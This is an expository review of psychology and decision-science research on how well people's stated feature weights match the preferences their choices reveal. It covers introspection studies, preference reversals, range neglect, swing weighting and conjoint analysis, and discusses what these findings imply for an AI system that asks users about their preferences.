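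Morris and colleagues recruited 300 Americans for each study and removed those who were inattentive or misunderstood the questions, which left between 235 and 251 per study. In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. One study used the same pairs for everyone, and the other generated new pairs for each person. In a third study, participants chose between real films described by features such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and at the end they had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

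Participants then rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the features they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. They also said which levels of the features they preferred. The researchers combined these answers into nine reported weights for each person. The correlation between a person's reported and recovered weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. On a scale from −1 to 1, the reported weights differed from the recovered weights by an average of 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21, respectively.

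About half the participants in the studies of homes had used a single feature, compared with 15 percent in the study of films. These participants have one recovered weight of 1 and eight of 0, so they get a perfect correlation by naming the right feature, as most of them did. Excluding them lowered the average correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Participants also knew a good deal about the relative weights of the features they had used, though less for films. When Morris and colleagues left out the features to which a person had given almost no weight, the correlations were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51. When they used only each person's three heaviest features, the average correlations were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42. Participants would not have done this well if, like the students who looked for zeros, they had known only which features they had ignored.

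Participants knew less about how they had combined the features. Between 35 and 47 percent identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. People who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report using one as people who hadn't. These mistakes could mislead an AI even if the reported weights are right. Suppose two renters give commuting the same weight, but one cares how many minutes she saves and the other only considers which flat is closer. A flat that is one minute closer to work will attract the second renter much more than the first.

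### What a stranger could infer

Since the weights can be negative, some of the correlation could come from common knowledge, such as that heavy traffic makes a home less appealing. Participants might also have inferred their weights from remembering their choices, as a stranger who saw those choices could. To test this, Morris and colleagues matched each of 421 observers with one of the original participants. The observer saw all 100 of that participant's choices, clicked on the same options, and then answered the same questions about the participant. Unlike the original participants, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

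The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' 0.80 and 0.57. The participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in recovered weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. In Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job applicant, by contrast, people who had never seen the file did about as well as those who had.

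Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible source of the participants' advantage, but they don't claim to have proved it. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than the others. This is evidence against two other explanations, that participants remembered earlier searches for a home or that they relied on theories about themselves, such as that they would hate to live somewhere small. Observers were also no better at judging people of similar age and background. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, mention a similar result from their earlier work on school choice, in which parents of high-school-aged children knew their own weights no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents.

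An AI that has seen 100 of a user's choices can fit the weights itself and has little need for her report. The report is more valuable when it can replace most of those choices. In the studies of homes, participants' reports were more accurate than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between reported and fitted weights. The mean forecast was 0.44. Three of the 147 predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic group, with a mean forecast of 0.32. However, the experts correctly predicted that 36 percent of participants would identify their own choice method.

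Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because a correlation based on nine features is imprecise. The researchers tried to identify the accurate people using questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, a reasoning test, an attention test and other measures, but none predicted accuracy. An AI therefore can't tell which users' answers deserve more trust by asking them how well they know themselves.

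### Fourteen choices, and fourteen more the next day

Few users would make 100 choices for an AI. Cash and Oppenheimer used only 14, each among three imaginary homes described by six features. A group of 239 people did the task and then repeated it with different homes a day or two later. With so few choices per person, the researchers used the group's averages to help estimate each individual's preferences. They estimated a utility for every level of every feature and then calculated the weight of feature j:

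weightⱼ = 100 × (max uⱼ − min uⱼ) / Σᵢ (max uᵢ − min uᵢ)

Here uⱼ stands for the utilities of the levels of feature j. The same calculation gave the flat-hunter's weights for rent and commute. Participants reported their weights by dividing 100 points among the six features, and also rated each feature's importance from 1 to 9.

The correlation between the divided points and the recovered weights averaged 0.54 on the first day and 0.53 on the second. The importance ratings did about as well, at 0.50 and 0.52. (For the comparisons involving divided points, the researchers used a logarithmic transformation, because weights that must add up to 100 are not independent of each other.)

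The reported weights were more stable from one day to the next than the recovered ones, with average correlations of 0.76 and 0.47 respectively. This doesn't show that the reports were more accurate, since a participant could have remembered her earlier answers or repeated a fixed belief about herself. To see why the recovered weights were unstable, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their first-day preferences perfectly on the second day, and the correlation for recovered weights rose to 0.75. They conclude that much of the instability came from people applying their preferences inconsistently.

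The more practical test is how well each set of weights predicts choices. The table shows the percentage of choices that the first day's weights predicted correctly. Guessing would get 33 percent right.

| First-day weights | First-day choices | Next-day choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Recovered | 92.9 | 83.6 |

The recovered weights beat the reported weights by ten percentage points at predicting the first day's choices, but the researchers had fitted them to those same choices, including the careless ones. On the next day's choices, the lead was only two percentage points. By this measure, asking people to divide 100 points among six features is almost as useful as watching them make 14 choices.

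To score a home from a person's reported weights, however, Cash and Oppenheimer also needed to know which levels of each feature she preferred, and they took that ordering from her choices. If her choices implied that she liked medium-sized homes best, a medium-sized home got the top score for size, although she had reported only how much size mattered. An AI without those choices would have to ask about the ordering or assume it. It could safely assume that people prefer a short commute, but not that they prefer a large garden.

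In a second study, Cash and Oppenheimer assigned 825 people to choose among homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners on a dating app. The average correlation between reported weights and weights recovered from choices was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all four cases. They also simulated people with perfect self-knowledge, who always chose according to the weights that real participants had reported. The simulated people's correlations were only 0.59 to 0.65, because 14 choices can't determine six weights precisely. The real participants' correlations were therefore not far below the highest that this experiment could be expected to produce.

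The shortfall is larger on another measure. The reported and recovered weights predicted different choices 14 to 17 percent of the time for the real participants, compared with only 6 to 7 percent for the simulated people with perfect self-knowledge.

### Why 0.80 and 0.54 are not comparable

The correlations in the two studies measure different things, so they don't show that the participants of Morris and colleagues knew themselves better than those of Cash and Oppenheimer. Morris and colleagues compared each person's weights across features, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer compared the weights for each feature across people. In the following invented example, three people divide 100 points among three features.

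| | Rent | Commute | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, recovered | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Ana, reported | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| Ben, recovered | 55 | 33 | 12 |
| Ben, reported | 54 | 32 | 14 |
| Cleo, recovered | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Cleo, reported | 60 | 28 | 12 |

All three people put the features in the right order, and each person's reported and recovered weights correlate at 0.95 or higher. But the reports don't show how the three people differ. Judging by their choices, Ana cares least about rent of the three and Cleo cares most, yet both report a weight of 60. Across the three people, the correlation between reported and recovered weights is exactly 0 for rent, commute and kitchen alike.

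Conversely, if everyone understated the weight of rent by 30 points, the correlation across people between reported and recovered weights for rent would be 1, even though most of them would have ranked the features in the wrong order.

Which correlation is more relevant to an AI depends on what information it already has. If it has none about what people want from a flat, even the order in which a user ranks the features is useful. But a system that has served thousands of renters already has the average weights, which in this example are 55, 33 and 12. Those averages are closer to Ana's recovered weights than her own report is, so relying on her report instead would make the AI's recommendations worse. Such a system needs users to tell it how they differ from others, and the correlation across people is the better guide to whether they can.

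### Would equal weights have done as well?

Reported weights predict choices much better than guessing does, but guessing is easy to beat. A harder test is to compare them with equal weights, which can be assigned without asking people how much each feature matters. Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that linear models predict outcomes better than human judges do, even with random weights, as long as each weight has the correct sign. His 1979 article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, became the standard reference for equal weights.

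A rough calculation shows how strong this competitor is. Suppose k features vary independently and their scores are equally spread out. The correlation between a person's true total for each option and a total that uses equal weights is

r = Σwᵢ / √(k Σwᵢ²)

For a home buyer whose six weights are 30, 25, 15, 12, 10 and 8, r is 0.90, and the two totals would agree on the best of three homes about 79 percent of the time. Equal weights would predict somewhat fewer of her choices, perhaps three quarters, because she wouldn't follow her own weights every time. The reported weights in Cash and Oppenheimer's study, which predicted 81.5 percent of choices, would probably still do better than equal weights, but by much less than they beat guessing. Much of their accuracy would come from information about which levels she prefers, which the researchers took from her choices.

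Equal weights do worse when a person's true weights are uneven. If one feature has a weight of 50 and the other five have 10 each, the agreement falls to about 67 percent. About half the participants in the homes studies of Morris and colleagues decided between two homes on one feature out of nine. For such a person, equal weights would predict her choice only a little over 60 percent of the time, so it would be well worth asking her which feature she uses.

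The experiments may also make equal weights look better than they would in a real market. When features vary independently, many of the imaginary homes are better than the alternatives on most features. Real homes that are larger or closer to the centre usually cost more, so with equal weights their advantages and disadvantages tend to cancel out. The choice then depends on the weights, and an AI gains more from knowing them.

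### When self-image is at stake

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (Carlson et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 2,191 participants that compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. Some of the experiments concerned how much people want to help others, a sensitive subject because it involves their self-image. Others concerned motives that usually don't involve self-image.

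The reports matched the choices closely in both cases and were more accurate than outside observers' inferences. In two of the experiments, the researchers shifted people's social preferences, and the reports changed accordingly. This is evidence that people don't just repeat a fixed belief about themselves, a possibility that the stable reports in Cash and Oppenheimer's study did not rule out.

Carlson and colleagues did find one bias, in that people whose motives differed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. An AI might meet the same problem with any feature that people feel they ought to care about. For example, a renter who thinks of herself as green may give a flat's energy rating more weight in her answer than in her choice.

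### Labelled features and real experiences

In all the studies of homes, the researchers chose the features, named them and listed their levels in a table, so participants never had to work out what they were responding to. Morris and colleagues suspect that people may be less aware of a feature's influence when nobody has labelled it, and that they may weigh features differently in real life than when reading a table. Someone who walks through a flat may respond to the light or the smell of the stairwell, neither of which appears on a typical list.

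A third study by Cash and Oppenheimer gives some idea of how much a list of features can leave out. They had 220 people choose among songs described by six features, including tempo, length and how easy they were to dance to. The average correlation between reported and recovered weights fell to 0.39, though participants were about as confident in their answers as people had been about homes. Participants then listened to three real songs that matched one set of descriptions. Only 40 percent gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen from its description, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

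This was a hard test, because the researchers had picked songs that people in a pilot study enjoyed about equally. Participants whose reported and recovered weights were closer together were not significantly more likely to choose the song they would enjoy most. When they chose a different one, they tended to lose less enjoyment, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The result also casts some doubt on using recovered weights to judge reports. An AI could learn weights that fit both a user's answers and her choices between descriptions, and still play songs she doesn't much like.

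The timing of the questions probably helped participants too. They had just seen the full range of every feature many times, so "how much did size matter?" had a definite meaning. Morris and colleagues had told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that questions would follow. Cash and Oppenheimer told participants to recall the weights they had used in the task, not to say how important each feature seemed to them now. By contrast, when an AI begins by asking a user "How important is the rent to you?", she hasn't yet seen the flats or chosen among them.

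## Experiments that change how the question is put

If the flat-hunter has a weight for rent before anyone asks, two questions that ought to reveal it should get answers that agree. Researchers can test this without knowing anyone's true weights by asking about the same options in two ways. If the answers conflict, at least one of them isn't simply a report of what the person already had in mind.

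Occasional conflicts prove little, because anyone can make a mistake. Conflicts that mostly run in one direction are stronger evidence, especially when the researchers predicted that direction.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known conflict concerns bets, whose features are the chance of winning, the amount to win and the amount to lose. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired safe bets with long shots. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average.

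In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot in 88 percent of pairs. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students priced the long shot higher. The opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, occurred in only 3 percent of pairs. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and their preferences were just as strong for the choices they later contradicted as for the others, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

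A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets and 66 students, showed which features were responsible. Students chose the safe bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and 34 percent of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses had no such effect on the prices they offered. The size of the possible winnings affected the prices but had almost no correlation with the choices (−0.03). A researcher who inferred the students' weights from their choices would have concluded that losses mattered and winnings didn't, but would have concluded the reverse from their prices.

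Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize, which is already an amount of money, and adjusting it downwards by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to make the effect go away. Fourteen students played the bets for real money, with long instructions, repeated trials and reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least some of their preferences. When an experimenter pointed out the inconsistency to 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed answers only after learning how they could lose points indefinitely, and two refused to change anything. In one transcript, a student chose the safe bet three times out of three and priced it at 400 points, but finally priced the long shot at 550. If he bought the long shot for 550, swapped it for the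 safe bet he preferred and sold that for 400, he would lose 150 points and could repeat the cycle.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, not just among students.

### Choosing an option and matching it

Pricing might be a special case because it involves money. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, found a similar conflict that depends on which feature people consider more important. One of their problems described two road-safety programmes. The first would limit deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the second would limit them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the people asked to choose took the first programme, which saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per additional life saved.

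Other participants saw the same table with one cost missing and had to fill in the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. This task, called matching, is a form of trade-off question. Someone who fills in $40 million for the first programme implies that $55 million would be too expensive. More than 90 percent of the matching answers implied a preference for the cheaper programme. So people seemed to put a much higher value on a life when they chose than when they matched.

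Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect, in which the more important feature counts for more in choice than in matching. Slovic had already found it within individuals in 1975. He had people adjust pairs of options until both seemed equally good, and later asked them to choose between the two. They mostly chose whichever was better on the more important feature, though their choices should have split about evenly if the options had really been equal.

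Later work extended the effect to other kinds of answer. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the main feature most often when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one. They favoured it less often when they rated the options, and least often when they matched them or gave them a monetary value. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) proposes that these differences come from the goal of the task. On this account, people who have to tell two options apart look for a good reason to take one, which the main feature provides, while people who have to make the options equal must think about amounts.

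This is a problem for the trade-off question, which has a definite answer even when the feature's range is unstated. The flat-hunter might say that 20 minutes off her commute would be worth exactly 200 euros a month, and then take the flat that is 20 minutes closer when it costs 250 euros more. An AI would therefore infer a different rate from her choices than from her answer. Neither rate is obviously the mistake. People may choose too hastily, favouring the option they can most easily justify, or they may match too mechanically, treating the task as arithmetic.

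### One at a time or side by side

Those studies changed the type of answer, but Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, changed only whether people saw one option or two. In one study, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer who would use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if they saw the experienced one and $32,700 if they saw the one with better grades.

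Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but they could not tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. Without a comparison, a feature they cared about had little influence on their answer.

If that is right, giving people the missing information should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. Player A held 5 discs and had 0.003 percent distortion, while Player B held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent distortion. Everyone learned that less distortion means better sound, but only half learned that most players range from 0.002 to 0.012 percent. The table shows the average price students were willing to pay.

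| | Player A (better sound) | Player B (more discs) |
|---|---|---|
| Range not given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range not given, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one CD player, and weren't told the range of distortion levels, based their price on how many discs it held. Students who were told the range recognised that player B's distortion of 0.01 percent was poor, and they offered $79 less for that player.

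In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from a single feature, her score on an unfamiliar exam. When the students knew only that higher scores were better, raising her score from 1,100 to 1,400 moved the average rating from 5.1 to 5.8 out of 10. When they also knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the same change moved it from 3.0 to 8.3. An AI that shows a user one flat and asks what she thinks could wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about its energy rating, when she just can't tell whether 140 kilowatt-hours per square metre is good.

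People can even value a larger set of goods less than a smaller one when they see the two separately. In Hsee (1998), people judging one set at a time rated 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, the preference reversed. The separate judgments are the worse guide here, since anyone who owned the larger set could throw away the broken pieces.

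But side-by-side comparison isn't always better. Someone who buys a CD player takes home only one and may never notice the difference between 0.003 and 0.01 percent distortion. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options often overestimate how much a difference in numbers will matter to them afterwards. If the AI has to predict which flat she will pick from a list, it should ask her about flats in a list, but her answers may not predict how happy she will be living in one of them.

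The same distinction may account for some of the gambling results, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose between bets in pairs but priced them one at a time. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, varied the task and the presentation independently. People who saw the gambles separately favoured the riskier ones whether they were choosing or pricing, and people who saw them together favoured the safer ones.

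### Importance ratings ignore the range

The flat-hunter's weights should change when luxury flats widen the range of rents, but people who rate importance directly barely adjust theirs, even when they know the range. Researchers measure this adjustment with an index that is 0 if people don't change their weights at all and 1 if they change them as much as they should. Monat (2009) collected the results in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. The index averaged 0.34 in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, by von Nitzsch and Weber, and was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance in Fischer's experiments.

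One explanation is that people have their own range in mind. Someone who rates rent as "very important" may be thinking of all the rents she has ever come across, and so keep that rating even when today's list runs only from 700 to 750 euros. As some evidence for this, Monat, Beattie and Baron (1991) found no sensitivity to the range in five of their six experiments. The exception used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, so they had only the stated range to go on. On this account the rating is sincere and may even be stable, but it is about rents in general, and an AI that applies it to today's list will misuse it.

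The weight people give an objective also depends on how finely the questioner divides it into attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight three objectives described by a total of three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives received more total weight when the researchers described them in more detail. This effect, known as the splitting bias, appeared with several standard methods of assessing weights.

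It could arise if someone spreads 100 points fairly evenly over whatever is on the list. If the list is rent, commute and kitchen, the commute gets about 33 points. If the questioner replaces "commute" with "walk to the station" and "time on the train", each of the four items gets about 25 points, so the commute gets 50 in total, even though the flats are the same. An AI that asks four questions about the tone of an email and one about its accuracy may likewise conclude that its user cares mostly about tone.

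### Swing weighting

Decision analysts use swing weighting to counter range neglect. Instead of asking "How important is rent?", they ask how important the swing from the highest rent on offer to the lowest is.

Suppose rents run from 700 to 900 euros, commutes run from 15 to 45 minutes, and kitchens are either old or new. The flat-hunter imagines a flat that is worst on everything: 900 euros, 45 minutes and an old kitchen. Asked which one feature she would improve to its best level, she picks the commute, so the swing from 45 to 15 minutes gets 100 points. She would next cut the rent to 700 euros, which she considers about two thirds as valuable as the shorter commute, so it gets 67. A new kitchen is worth a third as much to her as the shorter commute and gets 33. Dividing each number by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50 for commute, 0.33 for rent and 0.17 for the kitchen.

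When the luxury flats are added, rents run from 700 to 1,300 euros. She starts again from the worst flat, which now costs 1,300. This time she would cut the rent first, so it gets 100 points, while the commute gets 50 and the kitchen 17. The weights become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Both sets of weights correctly imply that she would pay 10 euros a month to save a minute of commuting. The method works here because she compared specific amounts each time and never had to say how important rent is in the abstract.

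*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared direct ratings, swing weighting and trade-off questions in two experiments. By Monat's summary, the index was 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for weights from trade-off questions. Both were far better than direct ratings but short of the ideal value of 1. One drawback of the trade-off questions was that they gave more weight to the most important feature than the other two methods did. Swing weighting doesn't remove the splitting bias either, because the person still works through a list that somebody else divided up.

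Monat gives an example in which an index of 0.62 isn't enough to change the choice. A buyer who says that price has 70 percent of the weight is comparing an Accord at $16,100 with a Cavalier at $15,900. The Accord is better on fuel economy, performance and style. If the analyst scores the most expensive car 0 for price and the cheapest 10, and leaves the weight at 0.70, the Cavalier wins easily because it is $200 cheaper. Fully adjusting for the narrow price range would cut the weight of price to 0.18, and the Accord would win. But at an index of 0.62, price still has a weight of 0.51 and the Cavalier wins by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat designed the example to produce this result by making the dominant feature one that hardly varies, and says that under-adjustment often doesn't change the final decision.

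Weber and Borcherding (1993) surveyed the evidence in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* and, according to Monat, concluded that analysts should stop relying on judgments of importance. Monat would instead keep those judgments and change the scale to suit them. The analyst asks a car buyer which price would be excellent and which would be terrible, regardless of what is on sale, and scores the cars between those two points. A $200 difference in price then hardly affects the score.

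In a test with 42 students and staff, this method ranked a Saturn above a slightly cheaper Cavalier for everyone, while swing weighting did so for 86 percent. Two thirds of the participants also preferred giving importance weights over swing weights. But Monat decided in advance that the Saturn was the right answer. It cost $100 more and was better by one mile per gallon and one point of style, so a buyer could reasonably prefer the Cavalier. The experiment shows that the method matches Monat's judgment about small price differences, but not that it recovers what each buyer wanted.

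### Features that people forget to mention

Every method so far starts from a list of features chosen by a stranger, who may choose the wrong ones. An AI could instead let the user write the list herself. Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested how well people do this. Participants listed their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, such as an MBA student's choice of internship. They then saw a long master list, ticked every objective relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written down.

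In three studies, people failed to think of nearly half of the objectives that they later recognised as their own. They rated the ones they had missed as almost as important as the ones they had thought of. The same thing happened in a real decision at a technology firm.

The *Rabbit, Run* experiment is a reason for some caution about these numbers. Its readers agreed that a description had affected them when it had made practically no difference, and people who see "good relations with colleagues" on a list may tick it for the same reason, because it sounds like something they ought to want. Some of the "forgotten" objectives may therefore have had little influence on anybody's decision. Still, it would be a mistake to treat a feature as irrelevant just because the user didn't mention it. In follow-up work published in 2010, Bond and colleagues found that people listed more objectives when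 given the names of broad categories, or when told that important objectives were missing and challenged to find more. These prompts suggest less of the answer than a finished list does.

### When giving reasons changes the preference

A question can affect what a person goes on to prefer, as well as the answer they give. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating the jams, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking. The average was 0.55 for students who rated the jams without analysing their reasons.

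Their second experiment is closer to asking people about a series of features. Some students choosing university courses analysed their reasons, and others rated every piece of information about every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, while rating many features makes the options seem more alike.

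Students may have no reason to like the jams that experts like, so Wilson and colleagues (1993) used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. Students chose a poster to take home from a set of art prints and humorous posters. Among those who had first explained what they liked and disliked about each poster, 36 percent took a humorous one, compared with 5 percent of the others. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their posters. Perhaps the appeal of a humorous poster is easier to explain than that of an art print but wears off sooner.

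Both the jam and the poster experiments had fewer than 50 participants, so their exact numbers deserve little weight. Other studies support the narrower claim that giving reasons harms judgment in some cases. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that it made people worse at judging the appeal of advertisements but better at estimating quantities such as the length of a river. Wilson and colleagues had earlier found that explaining an attitude changed it mainly in people who knew little about the subject. Some psychologists proposed that people choose best after a period of distraction, when they aren't consciously thinking about the options, but a meta-analysis and a large replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no reliable advantage. The evidence therefore gives some reason to avoid making users justify their tastes, though they can still be given time to think.

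Making a choice can also change how people rate the features. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, had 58 people rate 100 snacks for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, then choose between them in pairs, then rate them all again. The ratings shifted in favour of the chosen snack over the rejected one, both overall and on each feature, even though nutrition is a matter of fact. The shift was larger when the choice had been hard. Part of such a shift is a statistical illusion, because a snack that someone accidentally underrated at first will tend to be both chosen and rated higher later. Earlier studies that controlled for this still found a real change.

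Four further experiments found the same pattern when people considered the snacks in other tasks, without choosing between them. People who grade AI outputs also revise their criteria as they go. If an AI asks someone about features after they have chosen a flat, they may therefore give a tidier account than the reasoning that led to the choice, for example by saying that the flat they chose was also the quieter one.

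### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Slovic took the reversals as evidence that people often have no stored weight for their answers to report, accurately or not. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he argued that they work out a preference when asked, using whatever method suits the question. They start from an amount of money when asked for a price and look for a decisive reason when asked to choose.

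The economist Charles Plott thought this conclusion was premature. He and David Grether had tried in 1979 to show that the gambling reversals came from careless experiments, but the reversals persisted in their improved experiments. In 1996 Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they act on them. In his view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and their later answers are better evidence of what they prefer.

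Some experiments support Plott's view too. Chu and Chu (1990) put people who reversed their preferences through trades like the one that would lose the student 150 points a round, and most of them soon stopped reversing. But this doesn't settle which preference was the real one, because people can become consistent and stop losing money either by lowering their price for the long shot or by choosing it. Practice also has to be of the right kind. The casino's patrons had plenty of experience with gambling but little with naming a selling price for a bet.

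Some of these results can be explained without either view. A renter could have a fixed rate of 10 euros a minute and still ignore the range when she rates importance, because the question didn't make her use the rate. She could also forget to mention the kitchen. Those are failures to express a preference, and better questions can reduce them. Hsee's students seem to have lacked information, since they valued low distortion as soon as they knew what counted as low. This fits Plott's view well, although he had repeated practice in mind and the students needed only a single sentence of explanation. The prominence effect fits Slovic's view better. People had all the information they needed, and the two features and their numbers stayed the same, but the relative weight people gave the features still changed with the task. The poster study also favours Slovic's view, at least for matters of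 taste, because an extra question changed which posters people took home.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that an arbitrary number could shift how much people offered for products in general, while the differences between their offers stayed orderly. MBA students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, treated it as a price in dollars, and said whether they would buy each of several products at that price. They then stated the most they would pay, in a procedure that could commit them to a purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

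An AI could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. If it opens with "Would you pay 50 euros a month to save ten minutes?", the figure may raise every amount the user later names when discussing her commute, and her answers will agree with each other because they all follow from the first. However, the effect may be smaller than first reported. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another of the team's experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found an effect about half as large that was not statistically significant.

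## Stated criteria tested against purchases, travel and dating

Consistent answers can still be wrong, so researchers in several fields have checked them against choices that people have some reason to care about. Companies pay for this research because they lose money if they misjudge what customers want. Transport planners need to know which roads drivers will use, and psychologists want to know whether people are attracted to the kind of partner they say they want.

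### Rating features or judging whole products

Suppose a company wants to predict which camera a customer will buy. In the self-explicated approach, the customer rates how desirable each level of a feature is, such as a short or a long zoom, and how important each feature is. For each camera, the researcher multiplies each desirability rating by the importance of its feature and adds up the results. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) list CASEMAP as a method that relies entirely on these ratings. In conjoint analysis, the customer instead ranks, rates or chooses between whole cameras, and a computer calculates the weights from those answers, as in the laboratory studies of homes.

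Researchers compare the two by their hit rates, meaning the share of held-out choices that each method predicts correctly.

In a 1997 study of job choice, V. Srinivasan and Chan Su Park tested whether people's judgments of whole jobs improve predictions based on their ratings of individual features. They first used the ratings to find out which features mattered most to each person. Each person then judged whole jobs described only by those features, and the researchers combined the two kinds of answer. The ratings alone predicted slightly better than the combination, even though the combination included them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The judgments of whole jobs took extra effort and didn't measurably improve the predictions. This doesn't show that ratings predict better than conjoint analysis, which uses judgments of whole jobs, because the combined method used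 the ratings too.

One likely reason is that judging whole products gives too few answers to estimate each person's preferences well. If a camera has twelve features with three levels each, an additive model has to estimate 24 numbers for each person. Someone who judges 20 whole cameras gives only 20 answers, while someone who rates features gives a separate answer about every level. Conjoint methods can partly make up for this shortage by using information from other customers' choices. People who face twelve features at once may also look at only a few of them. As the comparison with equal weights suggested, moderately wrong weights often still lead to the right choice, so long as the desirability ratings are right.

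Importance ratings let people call every feature important. Srinivasan and Netzer (2007), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, replaced the ratings with questions that compare two features at a time, and chose the pairs to suit each person. They tested the method on digital cameras with twelve features. It predicted 35 to 52 percent more top choices correctly than traditional ratings and two rival methods, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis and the Fast Polyhedral approach. For example, an improvement of that size would raise a hit rate of 40 percent to between 54 and 61 percent.

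Srinivasan and Netzer were testing a method they invented, but its gain over traditional ratings is still informative. Both methods ask people directly about features, so much of the error in ordinary importance ratings must come from how the question is asked. An AI can change how it asks more easily than it can improve its user's self-knowledge.

The order of the questions may also matter. Hauser, Dong and Ding, in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, argue that open-ended conversations about preferences work poorly unless people first do tasks that make them reflect on what they want. The jam and poster experiments, where reflection did harm, may not contradict this, because those students had to write out their reasons, whereas a customer can also reflect by making a few practice choices.

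### Drivers who said they ignored the toll

When a user says "I don't care about that", an AI may drop the feature from consideration. The closest test of such answers comes from surveys about travel, health care and the environment, in which respondents choose repeatedly between options and researchers then ask which features they ignored. Economists call ignoring a feature attribute non-attendance, a term that Petrolia thinks Scarpa and colleagues may have coined in 2009. According to Hess (2013), surveys now routinely ask about it. The answers have practical consequences because analysts often use such surveys to estimate the costs and benefits of environmental policies, as Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026) note in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*.

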